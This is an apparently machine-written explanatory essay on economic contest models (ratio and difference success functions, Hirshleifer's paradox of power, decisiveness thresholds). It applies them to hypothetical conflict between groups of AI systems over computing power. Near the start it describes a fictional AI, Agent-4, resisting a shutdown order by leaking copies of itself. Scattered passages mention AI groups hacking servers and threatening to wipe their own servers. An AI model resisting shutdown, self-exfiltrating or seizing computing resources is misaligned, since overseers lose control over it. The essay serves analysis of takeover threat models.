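# Decisiveness thresholds: when contest models eliminate the weaker side, and what this implies for conflict between AI systems

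## Contests, decisiveness and the paradox of power

In economics, a contest is a situation in which rivals spend resources they cannot recover to improve their chances of getting something they both want. Examples include wars, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns. Economists use contest theory to work out how much each side will spend and what each will end up with. When the rivals are unequal, a recurring question is whether the side that starts with less can maintain its position or will be eliminated.

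The question also applies to AI systems. Suppose two groups of them share the world's computing power. One group serves people and has two thirds of the chips, while the other works against people and has the remaining third. Each can use its computing power to fight the other group, or to earn money, do research and build more chips. The smaller group might keep its third, catch up, or be eliminated.

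The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario that roughly fits this pattern. Agent-4, an AI system whose goals conflict with those of its developers, loses its place when the US government orders it shut down and sells most of its developer's computing power to the maker of a more trusted system, Elara-3. Agent-4 responds by leaking copies of itself and seeking support from governments that have their own data centres. Its plan assumes that the side with fewer resources can still gain something. *The Polarity Problem*, an essay on whether one powerful AI system would be safer than many, puts humanity's allies in the weaker position. It argues that we have a better chance if a tenth of all superintelligent systems are on our side than if everything depends on one system with a ten percent chance of being on our side. This argument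 works only if a tenth of the systems can keep some power against the rest.

### Fighting, producing and equilibrium

Each side in these models divides its resources between fighting effort and productive effort. The economist Jack Hirshleifer writes in *The Dark Side of the Force* that you can win a race either by running faster or by tripping up your opponent. Fighting effort covers all the resources a side uses to hinder its opponent, violently or not, and to keep from being hindered itself. For a group of AI systems, it would include the computing power used to break into the other group's servers and to guard its own. Resources used for fighting produce nothing, which is why economists also call this the choice between guns and butter.

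How much each side should commit depends on how much the other commits. A side's best response is the choice that leaves it best off given the other's choice. If each side's choice is a best response to the other's, neither can gain by changing only its own choice, and the pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium.

An equilibrium is in pure strategies when each side settles on a definite amount of effort. Some contests, such as those in which the higher effort always wins, have no pure-strategy equilibrium. If a rival is known to commit 10, the best response is to commit slightly more than 10. The rival then has to top that, and so on, until winning would take more effort than the prize is worth and one side gives up. The other side no longer needs to commit so much, so it cuts back, and the escalation starts again. The equilibrium of such a contest is in mixed strategies, meaning that each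 side draws its effort at random, with probabilities that the other side cannot exploit. The amount drawn can sometimes be zero.

### Two formulas for turning effort into success

A contest success function is a formula that turns the two sides' fighting efforts, F1 and F2, into their degrees of success, p1 and p2. The most common one is the ratio form, which Gordon Tullock introduced to study lobbying and similar struggles for favours:

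p1 = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

One can read p1 as either side 1's probability of taking everything or its share of the stakes. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the conflict, which is how strongly it rewards the side that puts in more effort. The odds, p1/p2, equal the effort ratio raised to the power m. A side with twice its rival's effort has odds of 2 to 1 when m = 1, which is a share of 67%. At m = 2 the odds are 4 to 1 and the share is 80%. At m = 4 the odds are 16 to 1 and the share is 94%.

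| Decisiveness (m) | Leader's share with a lead of 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% | 91% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% | 99% |
| 4 | 59% | 94% | 99.99% |

Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, treat m as a measure of how little noise affects the outcome. As m falls toward zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference. As m grows without bound, it becomes an all-pay auction, in which the side that exerts more effort always wins and neither side recovers its effort.

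*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls the formula "rich-rewarding" when m is above 1 and "poor-rewarding" when it is below. These labels fit the shape of the curve, because above 1 the leader's odds exceed its lead in effort. But they can mislead about who wins, because the formula measures effort, not wealth. A poor side that commits as much as a rich one has even odds at any value of m.

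Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, set a second formula beside Tullock's. In the difference form, success depends on the gap between the two efforts:

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(F2 − F1)))

In the difference form, k sets decisiveness. With k = 0.04, one of the values Hirshleifer uses, a side that commits 2 units against 1 gets 51%, while a side that commits 100 against 50, or 1,000 against 950, gets 88%. Under the ratio form with m = 1, the three figures would be 67%, 67% and 51%. The absolute size of the conflict therefore matters in the difference form. k is also harder to interpret because, unlike m, it depends on the units used to measure effort.

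The two formulas also give different results for a side that commits nothing. Under the ratio form, it loses everything to any opponent who commits anything, while under the difference form it still gets 12% against an opponent who commits 50 units. Hirshleifer defends the second result by arguing that a victor has to find and extract the spoils, which takes resources even when nobody resists.

### The paradox of power

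Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often improve their position through conflict because they have reason to fight harder, and that the richer side gains ground only when decisiveness is high enough. In the strong form of the paradox, both sides end with equal incomes despite starting with unequal resources. In the weak form, the richer side still ends ahead, but by a smaller ratio than it started with.

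Consider two sides with 100 and 50 units of resources. Each unit they don't use for fighting becomes one unit of output, and all output goes into a common pool. The pool is divided by the ratio form with m = 1, so each side's share of the pool equals its share of the total units committed to fighting. In the equilibrium that Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) calculate for a model of this kind in *Economics of Conflict*, each side would commit 37.5 units to fighting. The pool would then hold 75 units and each side would take half, which is the strong form of the paradox because incomes are equal even though one side started with twice the resources.

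The richer side could easily outspend its rival but has no reason to. Raising its spending to 45 units would increase its share to about 55%, but the pool would shrink to 67.5 and its income would fall from 37.5 to 36.8.

Suppose both sides begin by committing half of their resources to fighting, 50 units for the richer side and 25 for the poorer. The other half goes into production, which creates a pool of 75 units, and the richer side takes two thirds of it. If either side then moves one more unit from production to fighting, the pool shrinks by one unit. Each side bears that loss in proportion to its share, so the richer side loses two thirds of a unit by making the move, while the poorer side would lose only one third. The poorer side also gains more from the move, because adding a unit to a force of 25 shifts the shares about twice as far as adding one to a force of 50. The poorer side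 therefore gains by committing more to fighting and the richer side by committing less, until both commit 37.5 units.

If the richer side has 200 units instead of 100, only the weak form of the paradox holds. The poorer side would match the richer side's commitment if it could, but it has only 50 units and commits them all. The richer side commits about 62, takes 55% of a pool of 138, and ends with about 76 to the poorer side's 62. Its lead shrinks from 4 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, but does not disappear.

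Much of this is built into the assumptions, according to the lecture text *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, which works through a fight over a prize of fixed value. The equilibrium does not depend on the two nations' wealth (as long as both can afford it), but the model assumes that fighting skill is independent of wealth, so a much poorer country can be just as good at fighting. This is a serious assumption for AI systems, because a group with more computing power may also find better attacks per unit of computing power it uses. When the prize is very large relative to what both sides own, both commit all their resources, and with equal skill their rewards follow their resources. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, adds that starting resources do bring power, under a wide range of conditions, once the sides dislike risk or their products complement each other.

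The paradox also assumes that both sides find their best responses. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested a model of power on 279 people in 24 experiments and found support for it. There is less evidence for AI systems. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of fifteen studies comparing language models with human subjects, reports that the models are fairer, more cooperative or closer to Nash equilibrium than people. These tendencies can conflict, since a generous player may be far from equilibrium. The review found no published comparison of language models with people in ratio-form contests or all-pay auctions.

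Evidence from related games is mixed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), whose title states its main result, covers an all-pay auction and Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide their forces among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. In *Not Yet* (2026), however, people beat language models in a Blotto tournament. This is weaker evidence against equilibrium play than it seems, because a tournament rewards guessing the other entrants' habits, which an equilibrium player does not try to do. Equilibrium play seems a reasonable first guess for how capable AI systems would behave.

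### Four things that "elimination" can mean

Writers on conflict use "eliminated" to describe at least four different outcomes for the weaker side. Each model produces only some of these outcomes, so a value of m that "eliminates" the weaker side in one model may not do so in another.

In the mildest form of elimination, the weaker side puts everything into fighting. Economists call a choice at the limit of what is possible a corner solution, and the poorer side in the 200-to-50 example has reached one. It no longer exists as a productive economy, because it produces nothing and lives on what it wins. But it started with 50 units and finished with 62, so a corner solution does not necessarily mean defeat. This outcome is typical of models with a common pool of output.

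The opposite choice is for the weaker side to drop out and commit nothing. Hirshleifer showed in his 1989 paper that this cannot happen in a pure-strategy equilibrium under the ratio form. If the weaker side commits nothing, the stronger side can win everything with the smallest effort, so it would cut its effort to almost nothing, and the weaker side would then have good reason to return. In fights over a fixed prize with high decisiveness, the ratio form does allow a mixed-strategy equilibrium in which the weaker side stays out some of the time. Under the difference form, the weaker side can always stay out and keep the small share that zero effort leaves it. For a group of AI systems, that might mean surrendering most of its computing power without a fight and continuing to run on the rest.

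A side can also keep fighting and be no better off, on average, than if it had stayed out. In an all-pay auction between rivals who value the prize unequally, the one who values it less wins just often enough to recover what it spends.

People who worry about conflict between AI systems usually have extinction in mind. Extinction means that a side's share shrinks toward zero over repeated rounds, or that its income falls below the viability minimum, the least it needs to survive. A single contest cannot show a share shrinking over time. When winnings from one round become resources for the next, small losses compound: a side that loses a tenth of its share each round has about a third of it left after ten rounds and half a percent after fifty. Hirshleifer (2000), in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, concluded that because success makes further success easier, one side will probably dominate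 in the long run unless decisiveness is relatively low. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, models rival lineages that accumulate power over time, and asks whether a society moves toward equality, oligarchy or dictatorship.

When a side can be eliminated, it also matters whether p is a share of the output or the probability of winning all of it. A side that gets 20% of the output survives to the next round if that is enough to live on, while a side with a 20% chance of getting everything is eliminated four times out of five. Most models treat the two as interchangeable because the expected income is the same.

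A side can also fail by falling below the viability minimum, however its resources compare with its rival's. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) finds that a lasting balance between rivals with no authority above them requires both sufficiently low decisiveness and enough resources for each side to meet this minimum. In the 100-to-50 example, the two sides spend half of their combined resources on fighting and end with 37.5 units each. If each needs 40 to survive, both fail, even though the strong form of the paradox holds.

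## Dividing shared output: when the poorer side stops catching up

The poorer side caught up completely in the 100-to-50 example, but m was only 1. Working out what happens in more decisive conflicts takes the whole model behind *The Paradox of Power*. In that model, as Hirshleifer sets it up, each side has a fixed amount of resources R and divides it between productive effort E and fighting effort F, so that E + F = R. The two productive efforts combine into a joint income I:

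I = A × (E1^(1/s) + E2^(1/s))^s

A is the general level of productivity. The exponent s measures complementarity, which is how much each side's work adds to the value of the other's. With s = 1 there is no complementarity, and joint income I is A × (E1 + E2), the additive case. Fighting then splits the joint income according to the ratio form, so side 1 receives I1 = p1 × I and side 2 receives I2 = p2 × I.

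Both sides choose at the same time, and each takes the other's choice as given. Caruso points out in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict* that Hirshleifer meant these choices to describe a steady position somewhere between struggle and accommodation, rather than a decision between going to war and making peace.

The level of A does not affect how much either side fights. Doubling A doubles both the value of a larger share of the pool and the output a side gives up to get it. A technical advance that makes both groups ten times as productive would therefore leave their fighting efforts unchanged.

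### Equal incomes, up to a limit

Take the additive case with A = 1, so that I = R1 + R2 − F1 − F2. Suppose side 1 moves one small unit from production to fighting. Joint income falls by one unit, and side 1 bears a fraction p1 of that loss. In return, its share rises by m × p1 × p2 / F1, which is the slope of the ratio form, and this is worth m × p1 × p2 × I / F1. Side 1 does best where the gain equals the loss:

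m × p1 × p2 × I / F1 = p1

Dividing both sides by p1 gives F1 = m × p2 × I. But p2 × I is side 2's income, and the same reasoning applies to side 2, so:

F1 = m × I2 and F2 = m × I1

Each side's best fighting effort is m times its rival's income. This rules out unequal incomes as long as both sides can afford their best effort. If side 1 had the higher income, side 2 would be fighting harder. But the side that fights harder gets the larger share, so side 1 could not have had the higher income in the first place. The efforts must be equal, and each side takes half of the pool. Replacing I2 with half of R1 + R2 − 2F and solving for F gives the solution that Garfinkel and Skaperdas also reach:

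F = m(R1 + R2) / (2(1 + m))

Each side's income is then (R1 + R2) / (2(1 + m)). This equality is the strong form of the paradox, and it can hold at any value of m if the sides are close enough in resources. Together the two sides devote a fraction m/(1 + m) of their combined resources to fighting, which rises from half at m = 1 to 80% at m = 4 and 91% at m = 10.

The limit comes from the poorer side's budget. It can match the richer side only if F is no larger than R2, and rearranging that condition gives a maximum resource ratio:

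R1/R2 ≤ (2 + m)/m

The maximum resource ratio at which the rivals end up with equal incomes is 3 for m = 1, the critical ratio Caruso derives for that case. It falls to 2 for m = 2, 1.5 for m = 4 and 1.2 for m = 10. By the same condition, the highest m at which two given rivals end up equal is 2/(R1/R2 − 1). The two groups of AI systems with two thirds and one third of the world's computing power have a resource ratio of 2, so they would end up with equal incomes up to m = 2.

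Beyond the maximum ratio, the poorer side is at a corner solution where it puts everything it has into fighting rather than surrendering.

The poorer side never drops out in this model, however high m is, because staying out would bring it nothing. A side that is losing badly also gives up little income by fighting, because it bears only its own share of the lost output. At m = 10, a side that can expect 5% of the pool loses only 0.05 units of income for each unit it stops producing. In a fight over a prize of fixed value, by contrast, each side bears the full burden of its own effort, so the weaker side may do better to stay out.

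This difference also affects which values of m the model can handle. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) notes that economists typically assume m is at most 1 to ensure that a pure-strategy equilibrium exists. With a common pool the restriction is unnecessary, because the ratio form meets Garfinkel and Skaperdas's condition for existence at every m. In the results below for m = 4 or m = 10, each side therefore chooses a definite effort rather than randomizing.

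### A start of 4 to 1

With 200 units against 50, the resource ratio is 4, which exceeds the limit for any m above two thirds. The poorer side commits all 50 units in every row of this table, as in the earlier example with m = 1. The richer side still follows the rule F1 = m × I2.

| m | Richer side's fighting effort | Joint income | Richer side's income | Poorer side's income | Income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
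| 1 | 61.8 | 138.2 | 76.4 | 61.8 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 75.6 | 124.4 | 86.5 | 37.8 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 76.4 | 123.6 | 104.4 | 19.1 | 5.46 |
| 10 | 67.1 | 132.9 | 126.2 | 6.7 | 18.8 |

At m = 1 and m = 2, the richer side's lead shrinks from its starting ratio of 4 to 1, which is the weak form of the paradox. At m = 4, its lead grows. The paradox therefore stops holding for these two rivals at some m between 2 and 4, even though the poorer side makes the same choice throughout.

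The richer side never puts much more than 76 of its 200 units into fighting, and its effort falls again at m = 10, because a small advantage in force is then enough to win nearly everything. As m grows without bound, the richer side needs to commit only slightly more than 50 units, and the poorer side's income approaches zero. In the additive model, a single round comes no closer than this to eliminating either side. The poorer side still puts everything it has into fighting, but its income may be far below its viability minimum.

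The paradox of power concerns relative positions, but the poorer side often loses in absolute terms. If nobody fought and each side kept its own output, the poorer side would have 50 units. It gets more than that at m = 1, breaks even at about m = 1.4, and gets less in the other three rows. In the 100-to-50 example, it ended up equal to its rival but with 37.5 units instead of 50. A poorer side could therefore be "winning" in Hirshleifer's sense and still have good reason to want a truce that both sides would keep.

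When conflict is very decisive, inequality also raises total output, which is lowest when the two sides have equal resources. At m = 10, two sides with 125 units each would spend 91% of their resources on fighting and end with about 11 units apiece. If the same 250 units were split 200 to 50, the two sides would produce almost six times as much in total, and nearly all of it would go to the richer side.

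### When the richer side extends its lead

In the additive case, the model's equations imply a threshold of decisiveness above which the richer side's lead grows.

Set the poorer side's resources to 1 and let it commit all of them. Write F for the richer side's fighting effort, so that the two incomes stand in the ratio F^m. Joint income is R1 − F, and the poorer side's share of it is 1/(F^m + 1). The richer side's rule, F = m × I2, then becomes:

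F = m(R1 − F) / (F^m + 1)

Solving for R1 gives the starting resource ratio that leads to any particular F:

R1 = (F^(m+1) + (m + 1)F) / m

The weak form fails when the income ratio is larger than the starting ratio, or F^m > R1. Putting in the expression for R1, multiplying by m and dividing by F turns this into:

F^(m−1) × (m − F) > m + 1

For a given m above 2, the left-hand side is largest at F = m − 1, where it equals (m − 1)^(m−1). At m = 3 this maximum is 4, which equals the right-hand side, m + 1. When m is below 3, the left-hand side never reaches m + 1, so the richer side's lead shrinks whatever the starting ratio. When m is above 3, the left-hand side exceeds m + 1 over some range of ratios, and the richer side pulls further ahead in that range.

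At exactly m = 3, the conflict leaves one starting ratio unchanged, 8 to 1. The richer side then commits twice what the poorer side has, so its odds are 2³, or 8 to 1.

The range of starting ratios at which the poorer side falls further behind widens quickly once m is above 3. At m = 4 it runs from about 2.2 to about 235, so a lead of 2 to 1 shrinks to 1.85 to 1, while a lead of 3 to 1 grows to 3.7 to 1. At m = 10 the range runs from about 1.25 to around ten billion.

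The paradox returns at enormous ratios because a side with nearly the whole pool has little left to gain. At m = 4 and a ratio of 235 to 1, the richer side spends under 2% of its resources on fighting and already takes 99.6% of the output. If it were richer still, its fighting effort and its odds would both grow more slowly than its wealth. In either case, the poorer side gets a fraction of a percent of the output.

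One can also fix the starting ratio and ask how decisive the conflict has to be:

| Starting resource ratio | Incomes end equal up to m = | Richer side extends its lead above m = |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 20 | 22 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.67 | 3.2 |
| 8 to 1 | 0.29 | 3.0 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.02 | 3.7 |

Small leads are very hard to turn into larger ones. A side with a 10% advantage ends up no better off than its rival until m reaches 20. When two AI groups hold two thirds and one third of the computing power, the larger group keeps part of its lead when m is between 2 and 4.3, and extends it only when m is above about 4.3. These figures describe a single round, and small gains can compound over several.

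### When each side needs the other's output

The additive case assumes that the two sides' products are perfect substitutes, but often they aren't. One group of AI systems might run the chip factories while the other runs the power stations, and neither kind of output is worth much alone. Hirshleifer's s measures how strongly the two sides' outputs complement each other. Suppose the two sides have 100 units of productive effort between them. If one side supplies all of it, joint income is 100 whether s is 1 or 2. If each supplies 50, joint income is still 100 with s = 1 but 200 with s = 2.

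When s is above 1, the poorer side always keeps some production. The less it produces, the more its next unit adds to joint income, and this gain grows without limit as its production approaches zero. At some point, another unit of fighting is no longer worth the lost income. The poorer side can stop producing entirely only in the additive case.

The poorer side can come very close to putting all its resources into fighting. When the two sides start with 200 and 50 units and s = 2, the poorer side puts 36 of its 50 units into fighting at m = 1 and nearly 49 at m = 4.

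Complementarity also ends the strong form. Repeating the earlier derivation for any s, and dividing one side's condition by the other's, gives:

(F1/F2)^(m+1) = (E1/E2)^((s−1)/s)

When s = 1, the exponent on the right is zero, so the fighting efforts must be equal. When s is greater than 1, equal fighting efforts would require equal productive efforts, which is impossible if the two sides have different resources. The richer side therefore fights harder and produces more, and ends with the larger income. *The Distribution of Income in the Presence of Appropriative Activities* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1997) also finds, in a more general setting, that increasing a side's initial resources raises its share.

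The effect is large enough to change who gains. These are the income ratios for s = 1 and s = 2:

| Start | m | Income ratio with s = 1 | Income ratio with s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.32 |
| 2 to 1 | 3 | 1.38 | 2.12 |
| 4 to 1 | 1 | 1.24 | 1.77 |
| 4 to 1 | 3 | 3.73 | 4.37 |
| 4 to 1 | 4 | 5.46 | 6.12 |

At m = 3 and s = 2, the richer side extends its lead from both starting points, although m = 3 is still low enough to protect the poorer side in the additive case. The poorer side falls further behind because its production has become too valuable to give up. In the 4-to-1 contest with m = 1 and s = 2, each unit that the poorer side moves into fighting reduces the pool by about 4.1 units of income. Each unit that the richer side moves reduces it by only 1.3 units, because the richer side has plenty of production left.

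The threshold of m = 3 is not a general constant. Under the same equations, when two sides have nearly equal resources, the richer one pulls ahead if m² × (s − 1) exceeds s × (m + 1). With s = 2 the threshold is about m = 2.7, and it falls toward 1.6 as s grows. With s = 1 the left-hand side is zero, so the condition never holds, which fits the finding that small leads are hard to extend in the additive case.

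Economic interdependence, which people often hope will protect the weaker party, raises the poorer side's income in this model but weakens its position relative to its rival. In the 4-to-1 contest with m = 1, the poorer side's income is about 85 units with s = 2, compared with 62 in the additive case. Its weaker relative position could matter more than the extra income if the two sides will be fighting again next year.

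### Unequal productivity and unequal skill

So far the richer side's only advantage has been more resources. A group of AI systems could also be ahead because it produces more with each chip, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that this kind of advantage leaves the side that has it with a smaller share of the output. Suppose both sides have 100 units of resources and m = 1, but side 1 produces two units of output from each unit of resources and side 2 produces one. Side 1 gives up twice as much output for each unit it moves into fighting, so it fights less. It commits about 44 units to fighting while side 2 commits 62, and it ends with 62 units of income to side 2's 88, although it made three quarters of the output.

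This result depends on both sides' output going into a shared pool that they fight over. A side that could protect its own output would benefit from being productive. Still, the result suggests that a group of AI systems busy running the economy could lose ground to an equally large group that gives up little productive work by attacking it.

An advantage in fighting skill is much more dangerous to the poorer side. Skaperdas and Vaidya give a version of the ratio form in which one side has an edge even when efforts are equal, for example because of better military technology or favourable geography. If each unit of the richer side's fighting effort counts for four of its rival's in the 100-to-50 contest at m = 1, the best responses become 25 units for the richer side and 50 for the poorer, which is everything the poorer side has. The richer side's 25 units count for 100 against the poorer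 side's 50, so it takes two thirds of the 75-unit pool, and the incomes are 50 and 25.

The ratio of incomes is 2 to 1, the same as at the start. A fourfold advantage in skill has cancelled the paradox without any increase in m. The richer side doesn't get the full benefit of its skill, because it responds by fighting less, but any further improvement in skill would let it pull ahead. For conflicts between AI systems, this may be a more realistic way for the paradox to fail than a high m, since the group with more computing power can also use more of it to discover better ways to attack.

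The model also treats each side as a single decision-maker whose members never switch sides. Hausken (2012), in *The paradox and non-paradox of power for groups*, studies strong and weak fighters who sort themselves into groups and compete both within and between them. A small group can hold all the strong fighters or all the weak ones, depending on how decisive the fighting is within each group. Once fighting between groups is decisive enough, one group goes extinct, whatever happens inside them.

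This result differs greatly from Hirshleifer's, in which no value of m makes a side disappear. Group size is not fixed in Hausken's model, so a group can die out by losing all its members. AI systems that can switch sides, or whose operators can reassign them, look more like Hausken's fighters than Hirshleifer's two fixed camps.

### How people play the game

According to Abbink's *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, Durham and colleagues had pairs of subjects play this game in twelve treatments. They varied the endowments from equal to very unequal, set m at either 1 or 4, and either kept the same pairs together or changed partners every round.

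This is a good test because the two values of m lie on opposite sides of 3. At m = 1, theory predicts that the poorer player will narrow or close the gap from any starting point. At m = 4, players who start with similar endowments should end up equal, but a richer player who starts more than about 2.2 to 1 ahead should extend the lead.

Abbink reports that poorer players gained ground in the treatments where the model predicted they would, but not in the others. Players also fought harder at m = 4 than at m = 1. They generally fought somewhat less than the equilibrium amount, but still far more than in the cooperative outcome, where both commit as little as possible. Fighting less than the equilibrium amount is unusual, because people in contests over a fixed prize tend to spend far more than theory predicts.

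Poorer players also tended to hold some resources back when, in theory, they should have committed everything. Abbink is inclined to excuse this, since a player in that position can only err by committing too little. But holding back reduces the poorer side's income much more in a decisive conflict (high m), when that side is already worse off. In the 200-to-50 contest, a poorer side that holds back a tenth of its resources loses about 2% of its income at m = 1 and 28% at m = 4.

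An experiment by Carter and Anderton, which Abbink also describes, suggests that people can choose to put everything or nothing into attack when the situation is clear enough. Only one player's output was at risk, and the attacker moved after seeing the defence. In one of the three treatments, the attacker's best choice was to put everything into attack, and in another it was to put in nothing. Across all three, attackers chose their best response 86% of the time. Durham's players had to guess what their opponents were doing, which may be why some kept a little in reserve.

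Durham and colleagues thought that players in their experiments were also learning to cooperate. Choices were further from equilibrium in the sixteenth round than over the whole session, and pairs who stayed together were further from it than people who kept changing partners. When one player fought less than predicted, the other tended to do so too. Even so, equilibrium play dominated overall.

A drift of this kind doesn't have to harm the poorer side. If both sides cut their fighting in proportion, their shares stay the same and the pool grows. In the 100-to-50 example, if each side cut its fighting from 37.5 units to 20, each would end up with 55 units instead of 37.5. That is more than the 50 units the poorer side would have if each side kept its own output.

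Later experiments by Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found a stronger effect of the same kind. When the same players met repeatedly, fighting fell considerably because some groups stopped fighting, often after much early conflict. These groups reached peace only after players had sent costly signals that they wanted it. Even without repetition, fighting could fall if defeated players could destroy resources, presumably because victory was then worth less. A group of AI systems that could wipe its own servers before losing them could make a similar threat.

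## Fighting over productive resources: when small advantages compound

In the shared-output model, a side that loses a round loses income but keeps its resources. But often the fight is over the resources themselves. Hirshleifer opens *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* with examples such as gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners fighting claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting over harems. A miner who loses his claim also loses next year's gold, which could have paid for guards. Computing power is likewise both a prize and a means of fighting, because a group of AI systems that captures its rival's servers can use them to run its next attack.

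Hirshleifer calls these situations anarchy because nobody has authority over the contestants, but they can be orderly. Contestants may go on producing and fighting indefinitely, as long as decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the viability minimum.

### Why m has to be below 1

A few lines of algebra show how low m has to be. Suppose two sides hold a fixed total stock of resources between them, and each round of fighting divides the whole stock by the ratio form. Let f1 and f2 be their fighting intensities, meaning the share of its own resources that each side spends on fighting, and suppose these stay constant. A side's fighting effort is its intensity times its holdings, so a side that gains resources also fights with more force next time. If p1/p2 is the ratio of their holdings before a round, the ratio afterwards is:

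(f1/f2 × p1/p2)^m

The division lasts if a round of fighting leaves p1/p2 where it was. Setting the expression equal to p1/p2 and collecting terms gives (p1/p2)^(1−m) = (f1/f2)^m, and therefore:

p1/p2 = (f1/f2)^(m/(1−m))

The exponent m/(1−m) determines how much a difference in intensity matters in the end, and it grows very fast as m approaches 1. The table follows two sides that start out equal, when one of them spends a 10% larger share of its resources on fighting:

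| m | Exponent | Size ratio after ten rounds | Final size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 2.5 | over 12,000 |

When m is below 1, the final division does not depend on the starting ratio. Each round raises the previous ratio to a power smaller than 1, so the starting ratio matters less each time. At m = 0.5, if both sides fight equally intensely, a lead of 100 to 1 shrinks to 10 to 1 after one round, 3.2 to 1 after two and 1.8 to 1 after three. This equalizes the sides even more strongly than the paradox of power does, because it works from any starting point.

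At m = 1, the size ratio between the two sides carries over in full from one round to the next. If they start equal, a side that fights 10% more intensely grows by 10% relative to its rival every round and is 117 times as large after fifty rounds. One side goes extinct unless the two intensities are exactly equal.

The threshold matters less in a short conflict. After ten rounds, the more intense fighter is 2.5 times as large at m = 0.99, 2.6 times at m = 1 and 2.7 times at m = 1.01. An observer would struggle to tell these conflicts apart, although both sides survive in one of them and only one side survives in the other two. (At m = 0.99 the weaker side survives with less than a ten-thousandth of the resources, which may not be worth much.)

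The threshold doesn't depend on the whole stock being at stake in every round, which may seem unrealistic. If only a tenth of each side's resources is exposed in any one round and the rest is safe until later, the threshold is still m = 1, because the same division leaves both sides where they were. The process just takes longer. Keeping most of one's servers out of reach this year therefore delays the outcome but doesn't change it unless some of them stay out of reach for good.

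### Above 1, the starting lead decides

When m is above 1, the formula still gives a ratio that a round of fighting leaves unchanged, but this ratio is now a tipping point, so the sides move away from it instead of toward it.

If m = 1.5 and side 1 fights half as intensely as side 2, the exponent is 1.5/(1 − 1.5) = −3, so the tipping point is (1/2)^(−3), or 8 to 1. If side 1 starts 10 times as large, its effort is 5 times its rival's, and its lead grows to 5^1.5, or about 11 to 1, after one round and 362 to 1 after seven. If side 1 starts only 6 times as large, its lead falls to 5.2 to 1 after one round and 4.2 to 1 after two, and its rival overtakes it in the fifth.

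A poorer side can therefore still win by fighting harder, but the lead it can overcome shrinks as conflict becomes more decisive. If it fights twice as intensely as its rival, it can beat one up to 8 times as large at m = 1.5, 4 times as large at m = 2 and about 2.5 times as large at m = 4. As m grows without bound, this limit approaches 2, because the poorer side then has to bring more force than the richer one.

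If both sides fight equally intensely, the tipping point is 1 to 1 and the side with any lead wins. At m = 1.5, a 10% lead becomes 2.1 to 1 after five rounds and 244 to 1 after ten. A side just short of the tipping point can save itself by fighting slightly harder now, but if it waits a few rounds, it will need a much larger increase.

### Starving with m below 1

Constant intensities make the algebra easy, but the sides would presumably choose them. Suppose each side picks the intensity that gives it the highest income once the division has settled, and that m is below 1. Side 1's income is the part of its holdings that it doesn't spend on fighting, (1 − f1) × p1 × R, where R is now the total stock. Raising f1 increases p1 but leaves less of each unit for production. The best choice satisfies:

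f1/(1 − f1) = p2 × m/(1 − m)

The same condition holds for side 2 with the labels swapped. If side 1 fought more intensely, it would hold more than half of the stock, so p2 would be the smaller share. But by the condition, a smaller p2 goes with a lower f1, which is a contradiction. The intensities must therefore be equal, so each side holds half and f = m/(2 − m).

| m | Share of resources spent on fighting | Each side's income, if R = 100 |
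|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 33 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 9 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 1 |

The two sides are perfectly balanced in every row, but they produce almost nothing when m is close to 1. If each needs 10 units to survive, both fail once m exceeds about 0.89. The viability minimum can therefore end a conflict even when m is below the threshold of 1.

Both sides can also end up with less than they need at very low decisiveness if resources are scarce. With only 15 units between them and m = 0.1, they use about 5% on fighting, but each gets only 7 of the 10 units it needs. Making conflict less decisive would hardly help them.

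If the two sides devote different shares of their resources to fighting, one can fall below the minimum income needed to survive while the other stays above it. Suppose m = 0.9, R = 100, and side 1 spends 88% of its resources on fighting while side 2 spends 80%. Side 1 ends with 70 units of resources and an income of 8.4, and side 2 with 30 units and an income of 6. If both need an income of 7, only side 2 dies out, although without that minimum its share of resources would have settled at 30%.

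### What comes after breakdown

Hirshleifer writes that anarchy can break down into a more organized system, such as a hierarchy, or into a formless state he calls amorphy. In amorphy, contestants use resources as they find them and nobody tries to hold any. Fish in the open sea live this way because their food moves around too much to be worth defending.

High decisiveness seems more likely to produce a hierarchy, because it leaves a winner strong enough to impose one. The viability minimum could lead to either hierarchy or amorphy. If it eliminates only one side, the other is left in charge. If holding resources uses up more than they yield, both sides may stop defending them. For AI systems, amorphy might mean running on whatever hacked or idle machines are available that day, without trying to keep any of them.

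Dowd (1997), in *Anarchy, Warfare, and Social Order*, objects that Hirshleifer leaves out a third possibility, peaceful anarchy. He argues that because fighting uses up resources, rivals have reason to agree on rules, appoint arbitrators and punish cheats without a state. His main example is the Law Merchant, the private commercial law of medieval Europe. When the merchant John of Homing sold barrels of herring that turned out to contain sticklebacks and rotten fish, he made up the difference because other merchants would otherwise have stopped dealing with him. Hirshleifer accepts that everyone could gain from a peaceful settlement, but argues that under anarchy there is no higher authority to enforce one.

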